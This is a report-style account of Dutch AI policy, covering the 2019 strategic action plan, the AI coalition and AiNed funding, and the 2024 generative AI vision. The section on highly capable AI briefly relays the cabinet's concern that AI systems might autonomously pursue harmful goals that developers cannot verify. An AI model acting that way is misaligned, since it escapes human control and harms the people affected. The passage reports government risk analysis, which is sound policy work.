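# The Dutch national AI strategy, from the 2019 action plan to the 2026 cabinet vision

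## The 2019 action plan and its three tracks

The Dutch national AI strategy is the set of plans, funding programmes and policy letters through which the government has tried since 2019 to speed up the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and limit its harms. It began with the Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie (SAPAI, "strategic action plan for artificial intelligence"), which the cabinet sent to parliament on 8 October 2019. A public-private coalition and an investment programme then carried out much of the work. In January 2024 the government added a vision on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request. On 6 November 2026 it sent parliament a cabinet vision on all AI, the letter "Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence – kiezen voor AI voor iedereen" ("choosing AI for everyone"). In each document the government had to weigh economic competitiveness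 against the risks of AI and against public values, the Dutch policy term for interests the state must protect, such as privacy, equal treatment, autonomy, safety and democracy.

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from the technology and how it will pursue it, usually through research money, training, access to data and some position on rules. By June 2019 at least 25 countries had published or announced one. The European Commission had issued a coordinated plan in December 2018 and asked member states to work on their own. Dutch employers also pressed for action. In November 2018 the employers' federation VNO-NCW and several partners published "AI voor Nederland" ("AI for the Netherlands"). It is the only publication cited in the footnotes to the part of the Dutch government's *Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie* that argues for speed. The cabinet adopted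 its concerns that companies might do their research elsewhere and that winner-takes-all markets could leave the country dependent on others. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, reported that the cabinet gave AI top priority for the next twelve months in its 2019 update of the general digitalisation strategy.

### Letters, motions and ministries

Dutch ministers announce most policy by writing to the Tweede Kamer, the elected lower house of parliament, about what the cabinet intends. The house can question and debate such a letter, but the letter creates no law. After one of the letters that accompanied SAPAI, the justice committee sent the ministers written questions, which the Tweede Kamer (2020) printed with the answers the following May. A majority of the house can also pass a motion, a short resolution asking the cabinet to do something. The cabinet may decline but must explain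 why.

Three ministries were responsible for most AI policy: Economic Affairs and Climate, the Interior, and Justice and Security. Mona Keijzer, state secretary (junior minister) for Economic Affairs, sent SAPAI to parliament on behalf of seven colleagues, according to the cover letter (Dutch government, 2019). Interior minister Kajsa Ollongren coordinated policy on AI and fundamental rights. Sander Dekker, minister for Legal Protection, was responsible for the general rules on transparency and legal protection in the use of algorithms. Keijzer was responsible for those rules as they applied to companies and consumers, as well as for promoting growth in AI.

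### Eleven goals

SAPAI's main aim is to enable the Netherlands to realise the social and economic opportunities of AI and safeguard the public interests at stake, and so add to prosperity and well-being. The Dutch government grouped eleven goals under this aim into three tracks.

The track on using opportunities has three goals: AI should help solve social problems in areas such as health care and the energy transition, government should make the best use of AI in its own work, and AI businesses should grow. The cabinet wrote that companies decide whether the Netherlands leads or follows, so it would develop this track mainly with the Nederlandse AI Coalitie (NL AIC), a public-private partnership that started on the same day as the plan.

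When the plan came out, the police already used AI to pick out relevant images for investigations and to select promising cold cases. They had also set up a National Police Lab AI with university researchers, who study how AI can make police work more effective, the ethics of using it, and how to explain its results. The lab had proved a good way to attach top AI talent to the police. The cabinet was more careful with the courts, where experiments would proceed in small steps and, for the time being, not involve pending cases.

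For small businesses, the main instrument was a procurement contest called SBIR (Small Business Innovation Research). A public body describes a problem, companies compete with feasibility studies, and the best go on to build a prototype. The Justice and Interior ministries had already approved 21 feasibility studies for AI in the public sector, would choose the prototypes in 2020 and were preparing another contest with a regional partner. The rationale was that a state with purchases worth €73.3 billion can encourage innovation through what it buys. All civil servants in the country could also take a series of online courses on AI.

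The track on creating the right conditions covers research, education, data, and connectivity and computing power. The cabinet reported that the Dutch share of the world's AI publications had fallen from 4% to under 2%, mostly because other countries were doing much more. Every university with a bachelor's degree in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020 because they struggled to find and pay lecturers. The cabinet's response included €18 million for a new national supercomputer at SURF, the IT organisation of Dutch universities and research institutes. NL AIC was also to draw up a proposal for an AI research centre that would lead in Europe.

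The Economic Affairs ministry would take stock of ways to share data safely, such as the Personal Health Train, which sends the algorithm to the hospital's data so that the data never leave their source. The plan has little on computing power for companies. The cabinet thought capacity in the Netherlands and Europe might be insufficient for its ambitions, but the only action it listed was to work for European cooperation on high-performance computing from 2021.

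The track on strengthening the foundations has four goals: to protect public values and human rights, to make AI trustworthy, to keep markets open and consumers safe, and to guard security. Seven actions serve the first goal, and none of them obliges anyone to change or stop an application. Three are studies by outside researchers, including one by the WRR, the independent council that advises the government on long-term policy. Another is a letter on privacy that Dekker had already sent in June. The other three are an exploration of certificates for AI in the justice system, a "transparency lab" where public bodies can exchange knowledge, and a list of reasons for and against publishing government algorithms.

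The cabinet was firmer about markets, and in 2019 it asked for binding rules on digital technology first where competition and consumer choice were at stake. It wanted a European regulator that could impose obligations in advance on large platforms that act as gatekeepers, and it wanted to make digital mergers easier to scrutinise. It had also agreed to a European directive requiring companies to tell consumers when they set personalised prices automatically.

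Much of SAPAI consisted of work already under way. The police lab, the first procurement contest and the civil servants' course all existed before October 2019, and the cabinet wrote in the passage on AI businesses that the extra attention would come mostly from existing policy. Some of the largest sums had little to do with AI, such as a recurring €200 million for personal training budgets open to everyone below pension age. The new actions were smaller and included a residence scheme for essential start-up staff from the summer of 2020, AI advice for small firms from the Chamber of Commerce, talks with each sector about obstacles to data sharing, and an investigation into whether supervisory bodies could cope with algorithms.

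### Committed money and hoped-for money

The financial annex to SAPAI estimates the Dutch government's basic funding for AI research and innovation at about €45 million a year. The largest part, €15 million, helps companies take part in European technology programmes. Another €11 million goes through the Economic Affairs ministry to the applied research organisation TNO, public-private research and regional development companies. The Defence ministry spends €10 million on AI-related security research at TNO, other ministries together spend €5 million, and €4 million goes through the Education ministry and the research council NWO.

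The figures that made the news come from an explanation by the Economic Affairs ministry and do not appear in the plan. Computable reported them on the day the plan came out: €64 million of public money in 2019, an ambition to double that, and about €2 billion from the state and companies together over seven years. The €45 million and the supercomputer add up to €63 million, so the ministry's 2019 total probably includes that one-off purchase.

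| Sum | Purpose | Standing in October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| About €45 million a year | AI research and innovation, all ministries | Existing budgets |
| €18 million, once | Supercomputer at SURF | Committed |
| €10 million a year | Key technologies, with AI as one of them | Committed, AI's share still open |
| Double the €64 million of 2019 | Public spending on AI | Ambition without a budget |
| About €2 billion over seven years | Joint public and private investment | Target of NL AIC |

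Computable's report first describes the €2 billion as money the cabinet and companies are investing, but later as the coalition's goal, which fits the budget papers. Even if doubled to €128 million a year, the public contribution would have totalled only about €900 million over seven years. Companies and research institutions would have had to supply the other €1.1 billion, and no agreement required them to do so.

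General innovation schemes also fund AI, but they set no money aside for it, so nobody could state the amount beforehand. In the tax credit for research and development, the number of approved projects with an AI term in their description rose from 2,789 in 2014 to 7,491 (5.8% of the total) in 2018. Officials had not checked whether the companies running these projects were developing AI themselves. The cabinet was also looking into a new investment fund for long-term growth. In April 2021, Keijzer, Grapperhaus and Dekker cited the recently announced National Growth Fund, which later paid for the AiNed investment programme.

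### Were public values a condition?

SAPAI covers the effects of AI on public values only briefly. The cabinet considered these effects complex and potentially significant, so it addressed them in two other letters dated the same day.

Ollongren signed the letter on AI, public values and human rights. The Dutch government (2019) sets out in it the main risks for six values: non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, human dignity, personal autonomy and the right to a fair trial. For example, a recruitment algorithm that learns from a company where mostly men were promoted may rate women as less suitable, and an opaque algorithm makes it harder for people to contest a decision. The letter deals only with AI built for a single task, on the grounds that more general systems existed only in theory. Its new measures are a platform where public bodies coordinate their policy and a translation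 of "human-centred AI" into design principles for developers, starting with non-discrimination. Ollongren wrote that it was too early to judge whether standards and audits worked or were desirable, let alone to make them compulsory.

Dekker went further in his letter on safeguards for government data analysis. According to the Dutch government (2019), existing law, including the EU's privacy regulation (GDPR), was not specific enough to contain the risks of algorithmic analysis. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation has to explain the logic of profiling (the automated assessment of people from their data) only to the person concerned, and only when the profiling leads to an automated decision. Dekker wanted public bodies to inform the general public about all their profiling, and about analyses that predict, say, where crime will occur, except where openness would let people game the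 system. He also wanted public bodies not to use algorithms too complex to explain reasonably, and he wanted people who faced an automated decision based on profiling to be able to call in an official with the power to change it.

He also proposed that developers might be allowed to process sensitive data to remove discrimination. A model that predicts professors' salaries without using their sex can still disadvantage women, because it uses job level and women on average hold lower posts. Developers can find such a link only if they have data on the group in question, and the law generally forbids them to use data on characteristics such as ethnicity.

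These were proposals for later. In the meantime, Dekker issued voluntary guidelines for public bodies and planned to evaluate them shortly after the summer of 2020. The cabinet would wait for that evaluation before considering which guidelines were ready to become law. The guidelines did not cover companies, because many of them work across borders and the cabinet preferred European rules for them.

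There is some evidence that public values limited the economic aims from the start. The cabinet wrote in SAPAI that designers of government AI must take account of privacy, equal treatment and human dignity from the beginning, and that any restriction of fundamental rights needs a clear and proportionate basis in law. But the law already required such a basis, and the plan sets no test for the funding or the actions in the track on opportunities. One of those actions is to detect possible poverty early, and its description mentions no safeguard, although this use of AI could easily involve the kind of profiling Dekker was worried about.

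When the cabinet did connect the two subjects, it usually did so on commercial grounds. SAPAI argued that an ethical approach should strengthen both citizens' trust and the competitive position of European AI companies. Ollongren suggested that human-centred AI could become an essential export product, like wind and solar technology. This reasoning gives companies a reason to respect public values as long as customers reward it, but it doesn't address profitable applications that harm people. Ollongren acknowledged that privacy can conflict with security or with the fight against fraud, and asked for these interests to be weighed carefully and transparently, but she gave no rule for deciding between them. In 2019, the cabinet mostly handled public values separately, under different ministers and on a different timetable.

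The language changed after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. In a progress letter of June 2021, the Dutch government (2021) wrote that society could use the opportunities of AI responsibly only once there was a robust legal framework with supervision of compliance. But the same letter lists seven of the cabinet's own instruments, including the guidelines and a human rights impact assessment, and six of them are non-binding. The cabinet had not yet decided whether the seventh, a register of algorithms, would be binding.

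The government repeatedly postponed the law that Dekker had in view. In November 2020 it planned to consider in early 2021 whether parts of the guidelines should become statutory. In June 2021 it still planned to publish a proposal, but would align with the European Commission's new draft AI regulation if that offered enough protection. The Dutch government (2022) reminded parliament that the next coalition agreement had again promised legislation, this time for checks on transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, together with a supervisor for algorithms.

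### The yearly update

The cabinet had described SAPAI as an agenda that it would adjust every year, and had promised to report on it through the general digitalisation strategy, the Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie. It did so in June 2020. The Dutch government's *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie 2020* (2020) has a chapter of about nine pages on AI, with annexes on the status of each action and on funding, and the government wrote in the accompanying letter that it was also reporting on SAPAI's progress. In the matching sentence of the April 2021 letter, Keijzer and her colleagues named the action plan for digital connectivity instead of SAPAI. The Dutch government's *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2021) was a special edition because of the pandemic and the elections, and reviewed past results for a new cabinet.

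That new cabinet spread the subject over several papers. A 2023 government overview of AI policy refers to SAPAI, the digitalisation strategies of 2020 and 2021, a letter on the main lines of digital policy from March 2022 and a work agenda on value-driven digitalisation from November 2022, but not to a revised SAPAI. According to an internal government note, the government wrote the overview because Van Weerdenburg, a member of parliament for the right-wing PVV, had obtained a promise in June 2023 that it would explain how SAPAI related to its other AI papers. The government sent the overview to parliament with the first progress report on the Strategie Digitale Economie, the digital economy strategy that had taken over much of the economic side. The split of 2019 continued, with values covered in the work agenda and growth in the economic strategy.

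In March 2025, the Dutch government (2025) framed its second progress report on that economic strategy around Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak competitiveness, and agreed with much of his analysis. In May 2025, a government paper still described the core of Dutch AI policy in almost the same words as SAPAI's main aim, to realise the opportunities and safeguard the public interests. This wording is easy for successive cabinets to keep because it ranks neither goal above the other.

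## The AI coalition and the AiNed investment programme

SAPAI left much of its economic track to the Nederlandse AI Coalitie (NL AIC). The coalition's main achievement was winning money for the AiNed investment programme from the National Growth Fund (Nationaal Groeifonds). In 2021 the cabinet set aside up to €276 million for AiNed. The budget is now €189 million for 2021 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 the state had committed about half of it.

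### The founders and their themes

The coalition grew out of the Taskforce AI, a group of eight people who worked with the ministries on SAPAI. Cees Oudshoorn, director of the employers' federation VNO-NCW, chaired it. The other members came from the Economic Affairs ministry, TNO, IBM, Philips, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize, the software company Seedlink and Dutch Digital Delta, a public-private team for the digital sector. In July 2019, *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* (Taskforce AI, 2019) listed the coalition's founders as VNO-NCW and its small-business partner MKB-Nederland, the ministry, TNO, Dutch Digital Delta and the universities. The large companies on the taskforce helped design the coalition but were not listed as founders. By then, more than 60 organisations had expressed interest in joining, and by 2022 the coalition represented over 400.

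The coalition's work has five shared themes: skilled people, research and innovation, data sharing, social acceptance, and start-ups. Working groups on these themes were to develop knowledge that groups in energy, industry, security and other fields could use, so that each sector did not have to develop it separately. The coalition also has seven regional hubs, in Amsterdam, Brainport (around Eindhoven), Brightlands (in Limburg), Zuid-Holland, and the north, east and centre of the country.

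The taskforce treated public values as part of social acceptance. It considered questions about ethics and privacy legitimate, but warned that very restrictive rules would reduce the economic and social benefits of AI. It proposed to involve citizens, consumers and patients from the start, and to have ethical frameworks in use in at least four fields, including government, in 2021. Acceptance is a narrower aim than protection, though, because people may accept a system without knowing that it treats some of them unfairly.

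In its action agenda of October 2019, the Nederlandse AI Coalitie set targets for the next three years, including ten AI applications built and tested, a European research centre in the Netherlands and 400 extra researchers. Its central office would cost about €1.2 million a year. The Economic Affairs ministry had agreed to pay about €600,000 of this, and members would pay the rest through fees of €15,000 for companies with a turnover above €25 million and €1,000 for most others. The coalition's tasks included lobbying for more AI funding.

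### How much the founders wanted

The €2 billion figure that circulated when SAPAI came out comes from the taskforce's paper. A study by the consultancy Birch had compared other countries' public spending plans and derived scenarios for the Netherlands that ranged from €24 million to €150 million a year in extra public money. In the most ambitious scenario, the state would pay €150 million a year for seven years, a total of €1.05 billion, and companies would match that amount.

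AiNed's €189 million comes to about €19 million a year over ten years, less than the lowest scenario. The Growth Fund also set aside up to €143 million in 2021 for an education project built around a national lab, now called the Nationaal Onderwijslab AI. Even if all of that counted as AI spending over the same ten years, the two would total about €33 million a year, less than a quarter of what the founders' ambitious scenario required.

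### How €276 million became €189 million

The Growth Fund pays for projects that should raise the country's long-term earning capacity. A ministry submits a proposal, and an independent committee assesses mainly its economic effect but also its wider social costs and benefits. The committee can recommend an outright award, an award conditional on progress, or a reservation, for which the applicants must submit a better plan. The ministers who manage the fund follow the committee's advice unless a proposal conflicts with cabinet policy.

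State secretary Keijzer submitted the AiNed proposal in September 2020. Its twelve instruments were meant to address obstacles such as scarce talent, too little data sharing and unclear legal frameworks. In April 2021, the ministers of Economic Affairs and Finance announced in the letter *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Nationaal Groeifonds* (2021) that AiNed would receive €44 million outright and €44 million conditionally, with another €188 million in reserve.

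Four instruments could start immediately: a talent programme, two schemes for taking part in European networks and innovation programmes, and the ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. Research on public values had funding before most of the instruments for business did. The committee's reason was partly economic, as it saw the lack of clear social frameworks as one of the obstacles to using AI. However, the ministry committed none of the €44 million in 2021.

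A year later the applicants asked for the €188 million in reserve. In *AiNed* (2022), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds advised the cabinet to award €116.5 million and let the other €71.5 million lapse, which reduced the maximum to €204.5 million.

| Part of the request | Asked (€ million) | Awarded (€ million) | What the committee refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain projects | 33.2 | 5.5 | Five of six projects, and all exploratory ones |
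| Knowledge base | 41.2 | 41.2 | Nothing |
| People and skills | 55.9 | 49.8 | A one-day course for 35,000 people |
| Networks and other items | 57.7 | 20.0 | A €15 million contingency and part of the organising costs |

The committee's main objection was fragmentation. In 2021 it had asked the applicants to begin with one or two fields and a smaller budget, but their new proposal included more than ten instruments, six research topics, four fields and all seven hubs. The committee accepted that wide use of AI requires regional centres, but it thought the sums for organising them were high relative to the work involved. It also thought the one-day course added too little to the existing free national AI course.

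The chain projects were the most ambitious part. In each, researchers, companies and regulators try to get AI working in a complicated system, such as an electricity grid that has to cope with solar panels, wind farms and electric cars. The committee considered the approach unproven and paid for one project as an experiment.

In 2024 the conditional €44 million came up for decision. The applicants said they needed less for the original instruments and wanted to spend €15 million on three new projects of the chain type, renamed "system breakthrough projects". In *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024), the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds advised against funding these projects because the application did not describe their goals, their budgets or how the calls would work. It also recommended cutting the management budget by €0.5 million. That left €28.5 million: €10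 million for European programmes, €9 million for research fellowships, €8 million for ELSA labs and €1.5 million for management. The cabinet followed the advice, and the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering recorded that the remaining €15.5 million would lapse.

Of the €87 million that AiNed lost, more than €42 million had been meant for chain projects and their successors. In 2022 the committee called for a permanent public effort on AI, and it thought a temporary fund was the wrong instrument for that. It never argued that AI deserved less money. AiNed's total has since stayed at €189 million. The economic affairs minister's letter of July 2026, *Vaststelling van de begrotingsstaat van het Nationaal Groeifonds voor het jaar 2026* (2026), lists new decisions on seven projects, and AiNed is not among them.

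### What the money buys

By the end of 2025, the state had committed €93.6 million to AiNed's recipients. This figure counts money promised in grant decisions, whether or not it has been spent. The recipients had pledged €76.9 million of their own, and other subsidies added €178.1 million.

In 2022 the applicants expected private parties to contribute €1.27 for every euro from the fund, and the committee made that ratio a condition for the €116.5 million. Pledges so far come to about 82 cents per euro. The two ratios are not fully comparable, because the €93.6 million also includes grants from the first €44 million, and several instruments aimed at companies had hardly begun. But later grants will have to attract a lot of private money for the whole programme to come near the expected ratio.

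The largest recent commitment is a €50 million package. Computable reported that it pays for four innovation labs, where companies and research institutions try to bring AI products to market faster, and five learning communities, where companies and schools train employees together. The labs and communities work in health care, mobility and logistics, the technical industry, and energy.

The fellowships first went to junior researchers and are now also meant to keep senior researchers in the country. Over 100 small and medium-sized firms are developing AI products with support from the MIT-AI innovation scheme. Another four ELSA labs received their grant decisions in early 2026. When the committee approved the extra money for these labs, it said the plans seemed to focus on legal questions and asked the applicants not to neglect the ethical and social ones.

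Employee training has changed the most. AiNed was to reach 10,000 participants, but the programme and the ministry have dropped that target in favour of tailored training for individual companies, which they expect to work better. They may be right, but the change removes one of the few targets that an outsider could easily check.

#### An innovation lab from proposal to grant

The innovation labs were not among the four instruments that could start in 2021, so they had to wait for the second decision. The steps were as follows:

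1. In September 2020 Keijzer submitted the AiNed proposal.
2. In April 2021 the cabinet put the money for the later instruments in reserve.
3. In April 2022 the committee approved a revised plan.
4. Consortia of companies and research institutions then applied, and AiNed announced the four selected labs.
5. In the first quarter of 2026 the labs received their individual grant decisions.
6. They were due to start operating later in 2026.

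More than five years passed between the proposal and the grants, and the labs have yet to produce results. Part of the delay is due to how the fund works. In its *Jaarverslag 2024*, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds explained that parliament can approve the money only at two fixed times a year. The ministry and the project must then agree on milestones and payments, and officials often have to check whether a grant to a company is lawful state aid. The committee called the resulting delays worrying. They are especially harmful in AI, where the technology changed more between 2020 and 2026 than the applicants could have planned for.

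### The merger into AIC4NL

On 1 January 2025 NL AIC and AiNed merged into AI Coalitie 4 NL (AIC4NL), which now coordinates the programme and serves as the platform for its members. The two organisations had overlapped from the start. The coalition had helped write the AiNed proposal, both worked through the regional hubs, and in 2022 the applicants requested separate amounts for the coalition's network (€10.1 million) and programme management (€5.6 million). The merger was probably also timed to follow the end of the first grant for AiNed's management on 31 December 2024.

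AIC4NL's work for 2026 is mostly to start delayed instruments. It has to open the innovation labs, choose projects for a second round of learning communities, prepare a second round of fellowships and help more start-ups overcome barriers to growth. From 2026 to 2030, the programme is to aim its instruments more directly at building a national AI industry, as several recent advisory reports recommended. AIC4NL is also a partner in the planned AI factory in Groningen.

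### Companies on both sides of the table

Companies in the coalition help decide what public AI money should be for, and they can also benefit from it. The action agenda openly told prospective members that the coalition was preparing a considerable investment programme that would benefit them. The ministry helped found the coalition, paid half its office costs and submitted its proposal to the Growth Fund. Some people also had more than one role. Inald Lagendijk, who sat on the taskforce for Dutch Digital Delta, later received the grant for managing AiNed on behalf of the AiNed foundation.

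The programme has several safeguards against favouritism. *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (du Chatenier and Netten, 2022), the grant decision written for the government's enterprise agency RVO, gave the foundation up to €3.3 million to manage the first phase. It required the foundation to avoid conflicts of interest, give no company privileged access to its results, and make those results free to everyone. The foundation could gather the sector's wishes and help prepare calls, but public bodies such as RVO and NWO award the grants. The Growth Fund committee was also independent enough to refuse €87 million. Small firms are well represented, with 161 taking part by the end of 2025 compared with 15 large companies.

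These rules prevent one company from gaining an advantage over another, but they do less about interests that all the companies share, such as more subsidy or lighter regulation. Besides the companies, AiNed's participants at the end of 2025 were 39 educational and research institutions and two public bodies. The remaining category, where one would expect to find patient groups or civil rights organisations, was empty. Yet the taskforce had wanted to involve such groups from the start, and the coalition had planned to give end users and society a place in its strategy team.

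The coalition has continued to influence policy. A cabinet letter on AI sent to the Tweede Kamer in the parliamentary year 2025–2026 cites a position paper by AIC4NL, much as SAPAI cited the employers' "AI voor Nederland" in 2019. This time the cabinet also drew on other sources, including a study by the state investment company Invest-NL.

### Is there evidence that it worked?

The clearest outside assessment of NL AIC is in *Evaluatie PPS'en Kennis & Innovatie*, an evaluation of public-private partnerships. It rates the coalition as very successful at mobilising funds and as an example of how a partnership can respond well when a technology takes off. It also finds that NL AIC shows how much such a partnership can depend on outside developments. This is good evidence that the coalition did what its founders wanted, but raising money is only a means, and the dependence on outside developments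 makes any effect on the economy hard to isolate. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, companies have adopted AI with or without subsidy, so a rise in its use by Dutch firms would not in itself show that AiNed had helped.

The 2022 grant decision planned a mid-term evaluation of AiNed for mid-2025, but there is no sign of a separate report, so it is either late or unpublished. In March 2026 the research firm Dialogic began a study of the whole National Growth Fund, *Midterm evaluation National Growth Fund* (2026), with a final report due in the autumn. That report may not cover AiNed in much depth, because the fund has 50 projects and AiNed accounts for less than 2% of its roughly €11 billion.

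In 2022 the committee praised a plan to track AiNed's social and economic impact with TNO, the statistics office CBS and the information company RELX, starting from a baseline study. AiNed's long-term aim is for the Netherlands to keep or improve its place in an international AI readiness index, but the programme has since acknowledged that such rankings do not match its own indicators. Its results for 2025 are mostly about activity: €55.7 million in private contributions, a conference with 850 participants and the firms in the MIT-AI scheme. They are hard to compare with the coalition's 2019 targets, such as 400 extra researchers.

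It is too early to call AiNed a failure, since half of its money was still uncommitted at the end of 2025 and the programme runs until 2030. But the Growth Fund can no longer finance the permanent effort that the committee asked for in 2022. The government redirected the money for the fund's fourth and fifth rounds in 2024, and the fund no longer accepts new proposals. If the innovation labs or the experimental chain project succeed, another part of the budget will have to pay for any follow-up.

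## The 2024 vision on generative AI and its application inside government

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Dutch policy on AI and human rights was still based on Ollongren's 2019 letter, which dealt only with AI built for a single task. On 28 March 2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the social-liberal party D66, asked the government for one comprehensive vision on the use, potential and risks of new AI products such as generative AI (*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2023). She argued that some products already on the market could be very valuable in government work, but that AI also brought risks, especially in government. In April the Tweede Kamer adopted, by a large majority, an amended version that she had submitted with Rajkowski of the right-wing liberal VVD.

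The cabinet responded with the *Overheidsbrede visie Generatieve AI*. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation at the Interior ministry, sent it to parliament on 18 January 2024 together with the ministers of Economic Affairs and Education. Its sounding board included the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the trade union federation FNV as well as VNO-NCW and NL AIC, so civil society had a more formal place than in AiNed. The cabinet had resigned in July 2023 and stayed on as a caretaker, and it left decisions about new plans without funding to the next cabinet.

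### AI as a system technology

The cabinet called AI a "system technology", meaning one that affects every sector of society and therefore every field of government policy. The term comes from *Opgave AI*, a 2021 report by the WRR. The council compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which took decades to spread and had effects that nobody could fully foresee. The vision uses the term for AI as a whole, but Van Huffelen later used it for generative AI itself, in the answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024).

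The label helps to explain why the vision covers so many ministries, and why the cabinet chose what it called a learning approach, following developments and adjusting its policy as it goes. This approach is sensible when the effects are uncertain, but it also makes it easy to put off decisions, because the cabinet can defend more monitoring as a response to almost any risk.

### Opportunities and risks

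The Dutch government described generative AI as a production tool, a learning tool and a problem solver. It took these categories from the Rathenau Instituut, a public institute that studies technology and society. As a production tool, generative AI can write code, summarise meetings and simplify official letters. As a learning tool, it can explain difficult texts to pupils, and as a problem solver, it can help researchers design medicines and materials. The cabinet expected it to raise productivity, including in small firms, and cited evidence that AI helps less experienced workers keep up with experienced ones.

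A few American companies supply most of the models used in the Netherlands, and they already have the data, computing power and talent to build the next ones. The cabinet expected this to strengthen a winner-takes-all market, which could lead to unfair trading practices, higher prices and less choice. It thought Dutch organisations would find it almost impossible to win a place in that market. By June 2024 Van Huffelen took a milder view, saying that language models were competing strongly with each other and that it was too early to quantify the barriers for newcomers.

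Generative AI also makes disinformation faster and cheaper to produce. The cabinet cited research in which people had trouble telling synthetic faces from real ones and trusted the synthetic ones more. It added that fact-checking, public education and detection tools seemed to work less well against AI-generated content, and that this could destabilise elections. This is a weakness in the plan, because two of its own remedies are similar measures, namely teaching people to judge content critically and researching watermarks.

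Bias can enter a model through its training data or through the small and often one-sided group of people who build it, and the effects can go unnoticed for a long time if the model is opaque. The cabinet called discrimination by generative AI unacceptable and wanted developers to test their models for it repeatedly, because models can get worse over time.

An exception in copyright law lets developers copy works without permission for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holders have not expressly reserved the right. For online works, that reservation must be machine-readable. The cabinet saw a realistic chance that developers were breaking these conditions. It left open whether the exception covers training generative AI, which only the EU's Court of Justice can settle. In June 2024, Van Huffelen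 thought the exception probably does cover it.

The vision and its cover letter are harder to reconcile on jobs. In the vision, the cabinet wrote that most economists do not expect total employment to fall, although some workers may be unemployed for a long time and wages may drop temporarily. The cover letter, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2024), warned of unemployment in both the short and the long term. Both can be true if new jobs go to different people, but the letter alone gives a gloomier picture. The cabinet asked the Sociaal-Economische Raad (SER), a government advisory body of employers, unions and independent experts, to study the matter.

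#### Highly capable AI

The Dutch government also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as technology that performs at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It reported no scientific consensus that AGI existed yet, but it expected models to become much more capable. The computing power used to train them was growing fourfold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms 2.5-fold, a combined tenfold increase every year.

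The cabinet treated loss of human control as a kind of accident. AI systems might start to pursue goals more or less autonomously in a harmful way, and developers cannot verify that a model has correctly learned the goals they gave it. The cabinet expected this problem to grow once models act and decide on their own. It also mentioned deliberate misuse, such as fully autonomous cyberattacks and help with making new viruses.

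The vision's strongest proposals on these risks were for international talks, where the Ministry of Foreign Affairs was to argue for audits of the most advanced models before their release and for rules on making model weights available. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The Netherlands could only advocate such rules, because most of the companies concerned are American.

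### Four principles and six lines of action

The cabinet summed up its aims in four principles. According to the cover letter, generative AI in the Netherlands:

1. is developed and applied in a safe way;
2. is developed and applied in a just way;
3. serves human well-being and human autonomy;
4. contributes to sustainability and our prosperity.

Most of the principles on this list concern public values, and the last one combines economic growth with sustainability. SAPAI had separate tracks for public values and the economy. The cabinet did not rank the principles, and it wrote that it is possible to protect European values and stimulate innovation at the same time. The one limit it set on itself was that the government would not use generative AI that does great harm to people and the planet. It did not define great harm, and it noted that no standard method existed for measuring the climate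 impact of AI.

Six lines of action follow from the principles. The table gives one action for each.

| Line of action | Example | Owner | Planned for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Pilots with generative AI in public services | Interior ministry | 2024–2026 |
| Follow developments | A monitor of generative AI in public bodies | Interior ministry | 2023–2025 |
| Shape and apply law | Implementation of the EU AI Act | Economic Affairs and Interior ministries | 2024–2027 |
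| Build knowledge | Purchasing conditions for generative AI | Interior ministry | 2024–2025 |
| Innovate | AiNed's innovation labs | Economic Affairs ministry | 2024 |
| Supervise | Joint guidance from supervisors on the rules | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority | Ongoing |

The Interior ministry leads about two-thirds of the 32 new actions, while the Economic Affairs ministry is solely responsible for three. In 2019, by contrast, Economic Affairs led SAPAI. The change gave public values a stronger advocate but left the vision with few instruments for business. The most concrete of these are the innovation labs, which have been long delayed.

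Many of the actions are only commitments to explore, stimulate or investigate something. The action tables list an owner and a date for each action, but no budget. One action was to explore creating an advisory body on AI at the highest level, which might also work as a rapid response team. Five months later the ministries were still discussing what powers it should have and whom it should advise.

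### What the cabinet left to the EU AI Act

As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in the Netherlands. Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, six weeks before the vision came out. The act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, such as recruitment and law enforcement. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must give technical information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and limit "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm, and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

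The cabinet relied on the regulation for most of the risks from the models themselves. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, Van Huffelen referred to it when members asked about false information, discrimination by foreign language models, secrecy about training data and responsibility for harmful output. If a model showed signs of AGI, she said, the regulation would treat the dangers as systemic risks and require the developer to identify and reduce them.

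The cabinet looked to other European laws to address other risks. Competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, were meant to address market power. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design, and the GDPR protects personal data. Effects on jobs and energy use fell largely outside these laws, and the cabinet mainly promised research on them.

European rules make sense for models that companies sell across the EU, and a Dutch ban would have had little influence on an American developer. The drawback was the delay, since the bans would apply six months after the regulation took effect, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve months, and those for high-risk uses after two or three years. When GroenLinks-PvdA, the combined green and labour party, asked what additional national policy was needed, Van Huffelen listed measures she described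 as non-regulatory, such as the algorithm register, the ELSA labs and AiNed. She did not mention a Dutch law on algorithms of the kind Dekker had in mind in 2019.

### GPT-NL

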